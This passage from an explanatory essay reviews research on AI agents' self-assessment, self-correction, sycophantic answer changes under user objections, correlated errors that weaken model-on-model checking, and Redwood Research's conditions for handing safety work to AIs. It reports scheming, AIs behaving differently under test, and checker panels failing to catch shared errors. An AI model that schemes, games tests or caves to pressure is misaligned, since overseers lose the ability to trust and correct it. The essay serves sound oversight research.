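The agent should therefore check the disputed conclusions and report the others. Most of the disputed conclusions are sound, but 44% are not, compared with 3% of those that pass the self-assessment. In the software library example, the agent could try the attack on a test copy, which would settle the question better than either its own confidence or the evaluator's record.

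Sometimes the self-assessment is right and the agent is wrong to keep its conclusion. Agolli describes an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. Someone who sees only that an agent kept a conclusion its self-assessment rejected can't tell this agent from the one that found the real flaw. Training that rewards agreement between an agent's conclusions and its self-assessments doesn't distinguish them either, and may teach the agent to approve all its conclusions.

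Agolli therefore proposes that an agent's negative assessment of its own conclusion should always prompt scrutiny. It should force the agent to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so helps the agent tell sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

### What the argument still needs

The result in this example depends on the weights. If keeping an unsound conclusion is more than 95/45 (about 2.1) times as bad as keeping a sound one is good, deferring to every warning is again the best policy. An unsound conclusion would often be that bad for an agent about to do something irreversible. Agolli accepts that a warning can be a good reason to delay an action even when the agent should keep its belief.

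A larger gap is that no study has yet measured the signal the argument depends on. The closest evidence comes from classifiers trained on a model's internal states. Agolli cites work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which such a classifier scored 0.85 at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. But as Agolli points out, this measures whether an answer is correct, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. An answer can be correct despite bad reasoning, or wrong because good reasoning relied on misleading information. Such studies also don't show that a signal of soundness guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining hidden from its self-assessment.

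Even a signal of soundness that scored 0.85 would help much less than the one in the example. If its strength followed bell curves of equal width in sound and unsound cases, an agent using the best cut-off would keep about 22 sound conclusions and 12 unsound ones, and would score a little over 10 instead of 50.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, give further evidence that models contain information about their errors that doesn't appear in their output. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions, then had it judge its own answers. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it replaced a wrong answer, its stated confidence and other outward signs didn't predict whether the new answer would be right. A classifier that used the model's internal state did a little better than chance,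 with a score of 0.61. This evidence again concerns factual correctness, so it supports only part of Agolli's account.

Agolli suggests testing the rest by collecting investigations whose soundness researchers already know, including some that reached true conclusions by bad reasoning. Researchers could then strengthen or weaken the internal signal. If the agent is dissociated, this should change which conclusions it keeps without changing its self-assessment.

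### Whether language models can correct themselves

Self-correction means finding and repairing errors in one's own conclusions, with or without outside information. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models asked to reconsider their reasoning without such information often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises a 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, which found no successful self-correction by models that were simply prompted to criticise their own answers, except on tasks unusually suited to it.

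More recent work shows that the effect of self-correction depends heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. One task was SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Another was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

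| Model | Logic puzzles, before and after revision | Expert exam, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for the puzzles, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

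Solving such a puzzle is hard, but checking a proposed solution is easy because the model can go through the conditions one at a time. Checking is a different process from searching for a solution, so it doesn't necessarily repeat the same mistake. On the puzzles, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On the exam, revision changed 10.6% of Gemini Pro's answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points.

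Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models whose weights anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. If a model is right on a share a of questions at first, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

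(1 − a) × r − a × h.

Revision therefore helps only if the initial accuracy a is below r/(r + h), so the more accurate a model is at first, the smaller h must be relative to r. On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers (r) and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones (h). But it had started with 89% right, above the break-even point of about 87%, so it spoiled 159 answers and repaired 122. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right on only 17% of the arithmetic problems at first, and revision raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points even though it spoiled 19% of its right answers.

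The researcher Ken Tsui found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but do correct the identical error when it appears to come from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that Tsui found an average failure rate of 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced this rate by 89.3%. *Cross-Context Review* suggests having the model review its work in a fresh session, where it would see the work as if someone else had written it.

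In these experiments, researchers asked models to reconsider without telling them they were wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied a case closer to Agolli's warning, in which a user objects without finding a mistake. They replayed the same conversations with and without the objection, so that any difference came from the objection. On arithmetic problems, two Anthropic models responded in opposite ways.

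When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. This was mainly because it treated the objection as a reason to check, as Agolli recommends, and redid the calculation. It wrote out numerical working in 15% of its replies without an objection, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Under those four, at least 85% of the replies with working ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. It mostly gave in to the user, and most of its changes came without any visible recalculation.

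Redoing the work isn't complete protection. Huang and Zhang also replaced Sonnet's answers with worked calculations that contained one corrupted step. When the user disputed the result, Sonnet corrected the answer in 57% of replies to one objection and 38% to another. In the rest it kept the wrong answer, perhaps partly because the calculation looked complete.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that behaved more like Haiku. When the model was told it was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

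These results may understate what the best current agents can do. Zhang tested only open models, and Huang and Zhang ran most of their models without the extended reasoning that newer systems often use to check their work. Agents also don't always need to rely on their own judgement. An agent that writes a program can run it, and one that writes a proof in Lean can have a proof checker test every step, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did in November 2026 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude.

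### Models that make the same mistakes

When no such test exists, developers often use one language model to check another. Agolli's evaluator raises a false alarm. A checker that shares the agent's mistakes causes the opposite problem by approving a wrong conclusion.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors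 of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The damage depends on how accurate the models are as well as how correlated their errors are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

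p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies this to two equally accurate models. Its last column gives the share of one model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing.

| Each model's error rate | Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
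| 10% | 0.60 | 6.4% | 36% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and read their judgements with classifiers trained on the models' internal states. The measured correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different ones. Choosing a checker from another family made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In the table, halving the error rate helps much more. But if better models also share more of their errors, as in the last row, a larger proportion of the remaining errors will go unnoticed.

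Reading the models' internal states instead of their written answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 13.3% to 9.1%. The reduction came entirely from greater accuracy, since the models' errors were at least as correlated as before. An internal signal like the one Agolli describes might therefore help one agent keep the right conclusions without making it a more independent check on another.

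Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. In the worst group of tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this method could prove that at least 11% were. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

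Adding more checkers doesn't help much if they resemble one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

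Adding more such judges would never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The judges' majority answer was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, who themselves often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. That objection doesn't apply to mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 developers the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 got 17 of them wrong. No method of voting or choosing among these models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Seventeen is a small number, and it would include any problems with a mistake in the answer key, but the correlations between pairs of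 models predicted only about eight.

### Redwood Research's conditions for handing over safety work

People can often settle a single mathematics problem by other means. They would find it much harder to check AIs that were doing most of the research meant to keep later AIs safe. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which the AI safety organisation published in February 2026, discusses what would have to be true for this to go well. By "full deference" Redwood means more than adopting opinions. The AIs would do almost all the work of developing and aligning their successors, manage other serious risks and make the strategic decisions. People would also have no reliable way to stop them if they turned out to be dangerous. Redwood's main conditions are:

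- The AIs aren't scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while working towards their own.
- They accept correction and shutdown through an official human process, and leave long-term decisions about values to people.
- They try to do good work, and can do it, even on confusing, open-ended tasks where nobody can check the result.
- They reason well where feedback is poor or absent, without becoming deluded or forming echo chambers.
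- They stay this way through the equivalent of decades of work by thousands of copies, and make their successors at least as trustworthy.
- They have enough time to keep safety work ahead of growing capabilities while dealing with outside dangers, such as rival AI projects.
- People have tested the AIs' behaviour in ways that aren't misleading, for instance because the AIs act differently when they know it is a test.

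Redwood suggests that a reasonable target is for AIs to match the best human safety researchers, but says nobody really knows what level would be enough. The AIs needn't be perfect at first if they are good enough to improve their own judgement and that of their successors. This would be self-correction on a very large scale, much of it on questions of strategy and philosophy. The clearest gains from self-correction have come on puzzles where a model can verify each condition, so those gains are weak evidence that it would work on strategic and philosophical questions.

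Redwood Research would like the AIs to watch one another, so that some could deal with others whose aims or reasoning had drifted. This can work only if they don't all drift in the same direction. Copies of one model start with the same weaknesses, and Kohli's panel suggests that mixing models from different companies would only partly solve the problem.

The tests would also have to predict how the AIs behave on work that is too large or too risky to try out in advance. Redwood thinks testing could help developers improve the AIs but doubts that it would provide much assurance. For judgement on questions without feedback, Redwood suggests trying different ways of reasoning on similar questions whose answers people can find out, but warns that similar enough questions may be hard to construct.
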